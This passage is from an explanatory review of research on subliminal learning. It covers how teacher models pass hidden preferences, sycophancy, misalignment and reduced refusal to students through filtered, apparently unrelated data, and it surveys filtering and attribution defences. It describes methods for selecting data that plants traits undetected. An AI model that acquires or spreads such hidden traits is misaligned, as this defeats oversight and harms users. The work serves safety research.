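Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = *b* E[‖*J*(*x*)Δ<sub>T</sub>‖²] ≥ 0.

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Because Δ<sub>T</sub> points in the direction that lowers *L*<sub>T</sub>, the student's step also lowers *L*<sub>T</sub> if the average is positive, even though the student never trained on that loss.

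A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Suppose its liking for owls is *u*, and its output on a number task is 3*u* + *v*. The teacher's training raises *u* by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.3. A student with the same starting weights learns to match that output. Gradient descent changes *u* three times as much as *v*, so *u* rises by 0.09 and *v* by 0.03. The student gains 90% of the teacher's increase in liking for owls from the number task alone. If the student had a different base model, its number output might be −3*u* + *v*. Matching the same rise of 0.3 would lower *u* by 0.09, reducing the student's liking for owls.

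The theorem guarantees a direction but not an amount, and the inner product can be zero. It also covers only one training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines longer training in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

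The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps were nearly perpendicular to the direction that would improve digit reading, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component that helped digit reading from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, a very weak but steady alignment was enough to produce the transfer.

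How much passes also depends on what the student imitates. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) showed for the same kind of network that the number of extra outputs limits how many independent features can pass through them. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested a more ordinary channel, in which the student imitated only the teacher's outputs on digits. The teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. Two convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, while a small, simpler network passed on about 41% of it. Zhang and Chen also found that imitating extra outputs works less well once the teacher has moved too far from the shared start.

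The theorem does not cover the owl teacher. Its system prompt changes its behaviour but not its weights, so Δ<sub>T</sub> is zero. The theorem also does not account for filtering by content, which changes which outputs the student sees. To explain the main experiment, researchers have studied how the prompt affects the numbers and the model's internal activations.

### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, which lead to different predictions.

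| Explanation | What carries the trait | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled tokens | Numbers whose probability rises along with a word such as "owl" | The trait still passes when those numbers are missing |
| Divergence tokens | The few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens | The trait still passes when training ignores those positions |
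| Steering vector | A direction in the model's activations, which the student learns to reproduce | A trait passes that no single direction can produce |
| Log-linearity | Many examples that each correlate slightly with the trait | Examples chosen for this correlation work no better than random ones |

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed the first explanation after finding that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised the probability of "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl". In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the data, and the trait still passed. Most of the transfer disappeared when they instead excluded the positions of divergence tokens from training. This shows where the signal is but doesn't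 explain how a different choice of number makes a student like owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on steering vectors in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues calculated how the trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The two shifts grew more similar during training.

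They then removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, which prevented nearly all of the transfer even though the prompt was still there. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. Across preferences for 16 animals, those that transferred most strongly tended to be the ones whose vectors worked best when added directly to the base model (a correlation of 0.75). Four of the vectors had no direct effect, and none of the corresponding preferences transferred.

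According to this explanation, the vector makes the model talk about owls and also shifts its choice of numbers in an arbitrary way that depends on its weights. The filter removes all traces of owls but leaves the shift in the numbers. A student trained on those numbers learns the vector from the shift, and so also starts to talk about owls. A student with a different base model would not, because the same vector would have a different effect on its numbers, or none.

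A vector may carry a topic more readily than an attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used some teachers that loved cats and others that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did pass for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers after a loving teacher and 3% after a hating one. A student that names its teacher's favourite animal may therefore have become more likely to mention that animal without acquiring the teacher's liking for it.

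Other results suggest that a single vector is not the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the vector that best reproduced each skill. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with the student's 59.8%. On the random network, the vector did as well as the student on inputs within the training range but much worse on inputs outside it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students imitated a vector when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher had been prompted. However, they compared the prompted teacher's students with a vector taken from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the shift that the system prompt caused. They also tried to learn a vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers and failed, which is stronger evidence against the single-vector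 explanation.

Hadley and Gultepe's other main result fits the idea that the link between traits and numbers is arbitrary. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. If the link depended on learned associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened transfer.

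Log-linearity is a more general theory. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the observation that a model's log-probabilities have an approximately simple structure. For a system prompt *s*, a user prompt *p* and a response *r*,

log Pr[*r* | *s*, *p*] ≈ ⟨ψ(*p*, *r*), φ(*s*)⟩,

where ψ turns each training example into a vector, φ does the same for each system prompt, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. An example's correlation with a trait is then log Pr[*r* | *s*, *p*] − log Pr[*r* | *p*], which measures how much more likely the response becomes when the system prompt asks for the trait. Most unrelated examples have a small positive or negative correlation, and training on many with positive ones can add up to a large effect.

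Suppose each example pushes the model 0.01 units towards a trait and 1 unit in a random direction. After 10,000 examples, the consistent pushes add up to 100 units and the random ones to about 100, because they mostly cancel. After a million examples, the consistent pushes add up to 10,000 units and the random ones to about 1,000. This roughly explains why subliminal learning usually takes thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) likewise treats the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy evidence.

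Aden-Ali and colleagues used the theory to select data instead of generating it. They scored the pairs in existing preference datasets by how much a trait prompt increased a model's preference for the chosen response. They then trained students on the highest-scoring pairs. When the prompt asked for Spanish, the selected pairs contained no Spanish, but the student answered in Spanish. The effect also appeared in models from other families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way for sycophancy or misalignment increased those traits in several student models.

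Transfer between model families makes sense if different models respond to ordinary text in similar ways. A pair that correlates with Spanish in one model would then also do so in another. Strings of numbers depend more on the quirks of the model that wrote them. But faint traces of meaning could also explain some of the transfer. Feng and colleagues describe a related method, phantom transfer, in which a teacher's filtered answers to ordinary instructions passed a preference to models built on different base models. Researchers later found subtle hints of the preference in those answers, and people and language models could often spot them.

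These explanations overlap. Log-linearity could explain why small differences add up, divergence tokens could mark where they occur, and a steering vector could describe what a student learns from them. Log-linearity would also help explain how DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic even though few of the preference pairs involved disagreement with a user.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, whose rank limits how many directions the change in each weight matrix can take. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning exists only because of this restriction. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ranks. It peaked at rank 8 for the cat trait and at rank 64 for the eagle, owl and wolf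 traits. Transfer disappeared when they updated all the weights (full fine-tuning).

Transfer also depended on the surrounding text. One student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which states the model's name and maker. It named a wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the base model's 8.9%. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

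Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models, but interpreted this differently. They describe subliminal learning as a low-rank phenomenon with a more general process behind it. When they used steered teachers, students still learned the steering vector under full fine-tuning, though less strongly and less consistently. They suggest that under full fine-tuning, students of prompted teachers learn the vector too weakly for the trait to be noticeable. They also concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. Without this scaling, they found, a few very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal from the trait.

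Feng and colleagues have since shown that transfer can occur without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the setting for the size of each training step) at every rank, but low ranks needed a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, the rank-1 student named a cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

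More data closed the remaining gap. With 500,000 different sequences, transfer was strong at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a smaller dataset was less effective, and high-rank students that trained 40 times on 10,000 sequences acquired less of the trait than students that trained twice on 25,800. Simple gradient descent, without adaptive scaling, also worked with 100,000 different sequences.

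Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise each sequence. Low rank, penalties on large weight changes and additional data all make memorising harder, so the student is more likely to find the simple change that explains them all. A penalty on large weight changes did make the preference pass to high-rank students that had barely acquired it before. AI agents exploring the same problem in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) also restored transfer at rank 128 by training only the first 14 layers.

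Nief and colleagues' claim therefore holds for small datasets but not in general. The digit experiments had already suggested this, because Kitkana and Arora's small networks did not use LoRA. But Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so their figures show how strong transfer can be more than how strong it typically is. All 500,000 sequences also came from one teacher with one preference, while a real training set mixes many sources. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt used in training, so their results don't contradict the finding about context.

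### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Few developers train models on random numbers, but many have models rephrase existing text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a preference can pass through paraphrases that keep the original meaning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased each sentence several times. GPT-4o-mini scored the paraphrases for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal.

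They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a student whose teacher had no prompt. In a second version, the original sentences were hostile to the teacher's favourite animal, such as one describing dolphins as vicious bullies that terrorise other sea creatures.

| Teacher's favourite | Rise with unrelated sentences | Rise with hostile sentences |
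|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | not tested |

The hostile sentences barely changed the result. Training on so many sentences about dolphins could have made the student more likely to name them, but when the unprompted teacher paraphrased the same hostile sentences, the student's preference for dolphins was only 34.4%, close to the base model's 31.8%. The prompted teacher might also have softened the attacks, and a second judge model flagged some paraphrases for this. The researchers checked these by hand and found seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins, or 0.3% of those accepted, and two about eagles. That seems too few to explain rises of this size.

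The evidence is strong for only two of the five animals. The significance tests account for variation among the 50 test questions but not among repeated training runs, so the rises of two or three points could come from differences between runs. No person systematically checked the paraphrases for faithfulness, so a slight difference in tone could remain. Gisler and colleagues also point out that paraphrasing gives the student little reason to form an opinion about dolphins. Hostile text in which the model argued its own view might have a larger effect.

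### Why self-training meets the condition

Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. A developer who trains a model on another company's output usually avoids this condition. Self-training always meets it, because the teacher is the student's own base or a descendant of it. Self-training setups vary in how much the teacher differs from the student when training begins.

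In continued training, the student starts out identical to the teacher, so without a special prompt or distorted sampling, the student has no difference to imitate. A hidden trait can persist, but only because the weights already contain it. In restarted training, the student starts from the base model, while the teacher has already been trained away from it. Every feature of that change can affect the teacher's text, so a trait could return through answers that don't show it.

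A system prompt creates the same kind of difference even when the weights are identical. Constitutional AI resembles the owl experiment in this respect, because the prompt includes a written principle when the model rewrites its answers but not when it trains on them. Developers want the principle to carry over, but any side effects of the prompt might carry over too.

Pipelines that split a model into specialists and then combine them also meet the condition. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists, for example, all came from one generalist, so a habit one of them picked up in training could pass to the combined model through unrelated text. These pipelines often train the student on the teacher's token probabilities, which carry more information than sampled text. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on probabilities strengthened transfer in several of their experiments. In on-policy distillation,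 however, the student writes the text itself, and Feng and colleagues say it is an open question what effect their training choices would have there.

Using another developer's model as the teacher is not always a safeguard, because many open models descend from the same released weights. Tülu 3, for example, shares an ancestor with every other model built from Llama 3.1.

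## How long does a hidden trait last down a chain of models?

A student usually acquires only part of its teacher's hidden trait, but in a ten-generation experiment most of the loss came in the first round of training. Measurements of a single round seem to suggest that even a strong trait would disappear within a few generations, but that assumes every round loses the same share.

### How much passes in one round

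In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's willingness to answer harmful requests passed to its students. They made the teachers less likely to refuse by subtracting a direction in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. With this direction subtracted, the teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers discarded broken answers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, and tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests.

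They report the result as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

Each term is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely. The control student learned from the normal teacher's answers, so the ratio excludes any loss of safety caused by fine-tuning itself. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means complete transfer.

| Strength of the subtraction | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher → student | Ratio | Llama-2-7B: teacher → student | Ratio |
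|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% → 6% | – | 1% → 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% → 12% | 0.32 | 14% → 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% → 25% | 0.35 | 45% → 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% → 41% | 0.44 | 94% → 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% → 60% | 0.61 | 97% → 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen students became less safe gradually. These results are rough because they come from 100 requests and one student per setting. The teachers also wrote ordinary prose, which the researchers did not screen for subtle signs of the trait, so some of the transfer may not have been hidden.

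Ratios for other traits fall in a similar range. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the letter-counting teacher reached 95.2% accuracy, and its student gained 48% of the teacher's improvement over the base model. The teacher with the French habit used French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names, and its students picked up about a quarter of that.

In the Qwen experiments, a teacher that answered 92% of harmful requests produced a student that answered 60%. A teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%, and a teacher at 23% produced one at 12%. If trained students taught the same way as these artificially weakened teachers, most of the trait would be gone after three rounds, but König and colleagues measured only one round.

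### Ten generations of numbers

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Ryan Vo and colleagues ran the owl experiment as a chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 questions and answers in which every answer mentioned owls, even when the question was "What's on your mind?" This teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of random number sequences, and a filter kept only those made up of digits, spaces and simple punctuation. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on what remained and wrote the next 30,000 continuations. They repeated this up to the tenth generation, and only the teacher ever trained on text about owls.

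The researchers ran three such chains, each with its own teacher, and two controls. One control started from a model with no owl training and stopped after two generations. The other started from an owl-preferring teacher that mostly answered the number requests in words, which left its first student with only 444 training examples.

They gave each model in a chain 20 prompts asking it to choose an animal, for example as the subject of a podcast episode, and collected three answers per prompt. The simpler of their two measures is the share of answers that mention an owl. A human annotator checked 340 answers and agreed with the keyword count every time about whether the answer expressed a preference for owls.

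The other measure is an activation probe, which compares a model's internal state with that of the base. Let *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*M*, *q*) be the activations of model *M* at layer ℓ on the last token of prompt *q*. The owl training shifted teacher *s* away from the base by an average of

*d*<sub>ℓ,*s*</sub> = mean<sub>*q*</sub>[*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(Teacher<sub>*s*</sub>, *q*) − *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(Base, *q*)].

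To score a model in chain *r*, the researchers added the shifts of the other two teachers and scaled the sum to length 1, which gives a direction *v*<sub>ℓ,*r*</sub>. The score is how far the model has moved from the base along that direction:

π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*M*, *q*) = *v*<sub>ℓ,*r*</sub> · [*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*M*, *q*) − *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(Base, *q*)].

Suppose the activations had only two dimensions and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). A teacher that moved by (6, 8) would score 10, and a student that moved by (4, 2) would score 4, or 40% of the teacher's score. Leaving out the chain's own teacher when computing the direction keeps that teacher's quirks out of the measurement.

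The table gives the results for the three chains, with the probe score at layer 24 of 28 as a fraction of the teacher's.

| Chain | Owl mentions: teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Probe: generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| B | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| C | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 0.71 | 0.56 |

On average, owl mentions fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% by the tenth generation. The base model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so the trait lasted, but it did not amplify. Owls also came up on fewer of the 20 prompts, 15 to 18 in the first generation and 6 to 9 in the tenth.

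If every step had kept 55.6% of the trait, as the first one did, only 0.3% would have remained after ten steps. The transfer ratio from one round can therefore be a very poor predictor of how much of a trait survives a long chain. The first step differs from the others because its teacher learned the trait from text about owls, while every later model learned it from numbers. A trait learned from numbers may be easier to pass on through numbers.

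### Slow decay or a floor?

From the first generation onwards, the probe score closely follows a power law, π<sub>*k*</sub> ∝ *k*<sup>−0.11</sup>, where *k* is the generation. Each doubling of *k* multiplies the score by 2<sup>−0.11</sup>, or about 0.93. The score therefore falls by about 7% from generation 5 to generation 10, and would fall by the same proportion from generation 50 to generation 100.

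Vo and colleagues fitted this curve to the first seven generations, and it predicted scores of 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three. The measured scores were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. The match is close, but three generations is a short extrapolation for a curve that was already nearly flat. If the curve continued to hold, the score would be 0.51 at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100. It would eventually approach zero, but would take tens of millions of generations to fall to a tenth of the teacher's value.

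The average share of its predecessor's shift that each student kept rose from 95.5% per step between generations one and five to 98.5% between generations five and ten, so the shift did not decay at a constant rate. One possible explanation is that the teacher's shift has several parts, some of which students copy better than others. The poorly copied parts would disappear early, leaving the parts that students copy almost completely.

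The owl mentions are too noisy to show whether the trait would ever disappear. The researchers fitted two curves to the rate at generation *k*: 0.57 × 0.91<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls to zero, and 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73<sup>*k*</sup>, which levels off at 23%. At generation 10 the curves predict 22% and 25%, and the measured rate was 21%. With 180 answers, the standard error is at least three percentage points, so the data fit either curve. The curves would be easy to tell apart by generation 20, when they predict 9% and 23%. A standard statistical comparison slightly favours the curve that levels off, but it assumes independent data points, and each generation depends on the one before.

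Theory doesn't answer the question either, because the theorem on shared starting weights sets no minimum on how much of the trait a student gains.

### Owls that vanish with the system prompt

The researchers trained all the models with Qwen's default system prompt. They also tested them with an empty prompt and with one that called the model ChatGPT. The table shows results for the tenth generation, with the probe score given relative to its value under the default prompt.

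| System prompt during the test | Answers mentioning owls | Relative probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 38 of 180 | 1.00 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 3 of 180 | 0.67 |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | 0.30 |

Without the default prompt, the students never mentioned owls, but their probe scores stayed positive on all 20 prompts. The keyword count still worked without a system prompt, finding mentions of owls in 80% of the three original teachers' answers.

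The students had probably learned to show the trait mainly in the context in which they trained. Nief and colleagues found the same dependence on context after a single round, and not only with Qwen's own prompt. A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named its teacher's favourite animal, a wolf, in 98% of answers under that prompt and 13% with no prompt.

A positive probe score is weak evidence by itself. The score fell by 70% when the prompt was removed, so the internal trace weakened along with the behaviour. A model may mention owls only once the internal shift is large enough. The score is also not specific to owls. With the default prompt, students in the control chain that began with 444 examples scored 15% to 18% of their teacher's value, although they had not picked up the trait. That chain scored close to zero without a system prompt.

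Steering provides better evidence. Using the default prompt, the researchers measured the average difference between the activations of a tenth-generation student and those of the base model. They then scaled up this difference and added it to the base model's activations at layer 26 while it wrote. The steered model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with an empty one. Differences taken from the control chains produced no mentions of owls. The student's difference, when scaled up, could therefore still produce the trait in a setting where the student itself showed none.

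However, the added vector was large, at 93% of the length of a typical activation at that layer. At half that strength, which is closer to the size of the student's own shift, the base model mentioned owls in only 3% of answers with the default prompt and 6% without it. The experiment shows that the trait's direction survived, but not that adding a small vector would revive the behaviour.

Blank and colleagues had already found internal changes without matching behaviour after one round. They steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those vectors even though they had no recognisable effect on what the students wrote. It is unknown whether a model that no longer mentions owls can still pass the preference to its own student. An outside auditor would need the original teachers to build this probe.

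### Why some chains never start

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers with the same recipe and different random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number continuations that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers trained each teacher's first student on everything that passed, so the training sets ranged from 444 examples to nearly 29,000.

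To test the effect of size alone, they drew 444 examples at random from the data of chain A, where the trait had passed on. Students trained on these samples mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set and 2.5% for the base model. These rates come from an older set of prompts, so they are not comparable with the rates in the chains. A small training set was therefore enough to stop the trait at the first step. A developer who kept generating data until the set was full might not get the same protection.

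Passing on the trait depended on more than the number of training examples. The team retrained one teacher with a rank-64 adapter, and it mentioned owls in 83% of its sampled number continuations. Only 4,467 of its 30,000 continuations passed the filter, and a student trained on them mentioned an owl in 1 of 60 answers. Training on the same number of examples from chain A gave a rate of 15%. The filter may have kept the continuations that the trait affected least. If so, a trait that shows up everywhere may be harder to pass on through filtered data than one that stays out of unrelated tasks.

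The researchers chose chain A's seed in advance, but they picked the teachers of chains B and C because much of their output passed the filter. The slow decay therefore describes favourable cases, and two of the eight teachers lost more than 97% of their output to the filter. The decay rate probably also depends on the training setup. The chains used rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers only, and Feng and colleagues found that the rank and the number of different examples both strongly affect how much of a trait passes from teacher to student in one round.

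The owl chains tested a harmless preference that is easy to instil, in just one model with 7 billion parameters. Harmful traits may start out much weaker. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that students of a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time after training on numbers and 8% after training on filtered reasoning. A trait at that level could be hard to detect after a few more rounds, even if it faded as slowly as the owl preference did. The owl chains also restarted each generation from the base model, so they do not test continued preference training, in which Roe and colleagues saw visible traits grow.

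## What does filtering the training data catch?

The owl preference lasted ten generations even though a filter had removed every word from the number sequences. Filters work much better when the examples that teach a trait also display it. Researchers have tested most filters on a single round of training, so the results are only indirect evidence of how filtering would affect a trait over many rounds.

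### Reading the examples

The simplest filters reject bad examples based only on their text, using a keyword list, a person or another language model. This can work almost perfectly on an overt trait. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. For each of several ranking methods, they then removed the 6,000 worst-ranked examples and trained again.

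| Ranking method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge, one of Google's Gemini models, had a written description of the trait, and reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. The gradient method removed more bad examples than the activation-shift method but reduced misalignment less, so some bad examples must contribute more to misalignment than others.

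Cloud and colleagues looked for the teachers' traits in their filtered subliminal data. They prompted language models to classify the data, used in-context learning, and inspected many examples by hand. Neither automated method detected the traits reliably, and the researchers found no sign of them by eye.

A later test gave a language model more help and got the same result. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, GPT-5.4-mini examined number sequences from a teacher model that favored one animal, and proposed system prompts that might have produced them. It received feedback on how well each proposal fitted the data and could revise over many rounds, but it never named the animal in 20 runs.

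### Finding a trait nobody has named

The same paper shows that the numbers do contain the answer. Suppose a teacher with system prompt *s*\* wrote the data, and let *L*(*s*) be the average loss of the original model on that data when its system prompt is *s*. Then

*L*(*s*) = *H* + KL(*p*(· | *s*\*) ‖ *p*(· | *s*)),

where *H* is the teacher's own unpredictability, which doesn't depend on *s*, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. KL is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so the teacher's prompt gives the lowest expected loss. Finding the hidden trait becomes a search for the prompt that makes the data most probable.

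The paper's search method, SALVE, replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them on the data. It then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the reply one sentence at a time, keeping those that best fit the data. SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method of the same kind identified it in 7, and seven other search methods never did.

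SALVE also identified the animal in data that barely changed a student's preferences, so a positive result doesn't mean that a student will acquire the trait. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same level of dilution at which students began to acquire the preference. It was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. This is a concern for self-training because later teachers usually get their traits from changed weights, whose effects a short prompt may not describe well.

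SALVE also worked on ordinary preference pairs that researchers had selected to transmit sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all the student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never contained hints of either trait.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for an unknown trait in the weights instead. They use one teacher model to generate several datasets on different tasks, then train a fresh copy of the base model on each. The tasks should change the weights in different ways, while a trait of the teacher should change them in much the same way each time. Their method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance across datasets. For example, if the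 change along the trait's direction averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the change along a skill's direction averages 5 with a variance of 4, the ratio of average to variance is 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill.

The method recovered animal preferences without any labels, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance. But the method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait. A harmless habit that models learn from every dataset, such as a way of laying out answers, could presumably score as well as a hidden trait. Someone has to amplify the direction in a model and read the outputs to find out what it represents.

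### Scoring each example's influence

Training data attribution starts from a known behaviour and estimates how much each example contributed to it, whatever the example's text is about. The classic version uses gradients. If φ measures the behaviour and *L*(*z*) is the loss on example *z*, the influence of *z* is

−∇φ<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

The score is high when learning from the example moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. Here *H* is the Hessian (not the unpredictability above), a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC.

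Activations offer a cheaper route. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. To screen a training example, they compare the response in the data with the one the model would have written itself:

score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*<sub>data</sub>) − *a*(*x*, *y*<sub>model</sub>)].

Here *v* is the persona vector and *a*(*x*, *y*) is the average activation for prompt *x* and response *y*. Suppose the response in the data measures 3.0 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own response measures 1.2. The score is then 1.8, and training on the example should make the model more sycophantic.

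*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this score and a simpler one that drops the model's own response. On 1,000 examples, the full score took 142 seconds and the simple one 57, compared with 1,161 for gradient-based influence. Both did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They did much worse on maths solutions containing mistakes, which can also make a model more "evil" even though they don't look evil themselves. The simple score sometimes failed entirely on these solutions.

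Kowal and colleagues also screened a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% ranked safest by the simple score gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The safety gain was small in absolute terms because the full dataset did little harm.

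In self-training, the full score can't detect a trait shared by all the model's responses. If the current model wrote the training responses, the two terms in the bracket have the same average, so the score averages zero however sycophantic the responses are. It can still flag a response that is unusually sycophantic for the model. The simple score would still be high for sycophantic responses. In a restarted loop, comparing the data with the base model's responses would solve the problem for any trait that the base model lacks.

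### When attribution works on preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends this idea to DPO and reports the best result on a trait that nobody planted. During DPO, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B started to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse, provided the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a vector from the difference between the later and earlier models' responses to such requests. They then built a vector for each training pair from the difference between its chosen and rejected responses, and ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched the first one.

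Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, while swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing. A gradient method cost $320 and a language model judge cost $500, and both reduced the behaviour less at this scale.

The top-ranked pairs were plainly relevant. In each of the first five, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one declined. A patient reader could have found these pairs, but the method's main advantage was finding them with little effort among hundreds of thousands of others.

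Blank and colleagues applied the same method to the sycophancy that OLMo 3 acquired during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs barely reduced it. They also used logit-linear selection, the scoring method based on log-linearity, to find the 25,000 most sycophantic of the pairs that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B had written. Training on those pairs raised sycophancy less than three percentage points more than training on 25,000 random pairs, and with OLMo 3's usual settings there was no difference. Removing them didn't help either. In Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset, logit-linear selection did find pairs that made a model more sycophantic.

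Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal in OLMo 3's data is diffuse, meaning that a great many examples each contribute a little. If 1,000 pairs caused the whole effect, a good ranking could find them, and removing them would end it. But if all 260,000 pairs contribute equally, removing any 60,000 cuts the signal by 23%, and a ranking of the pairs mostly reflects noise.

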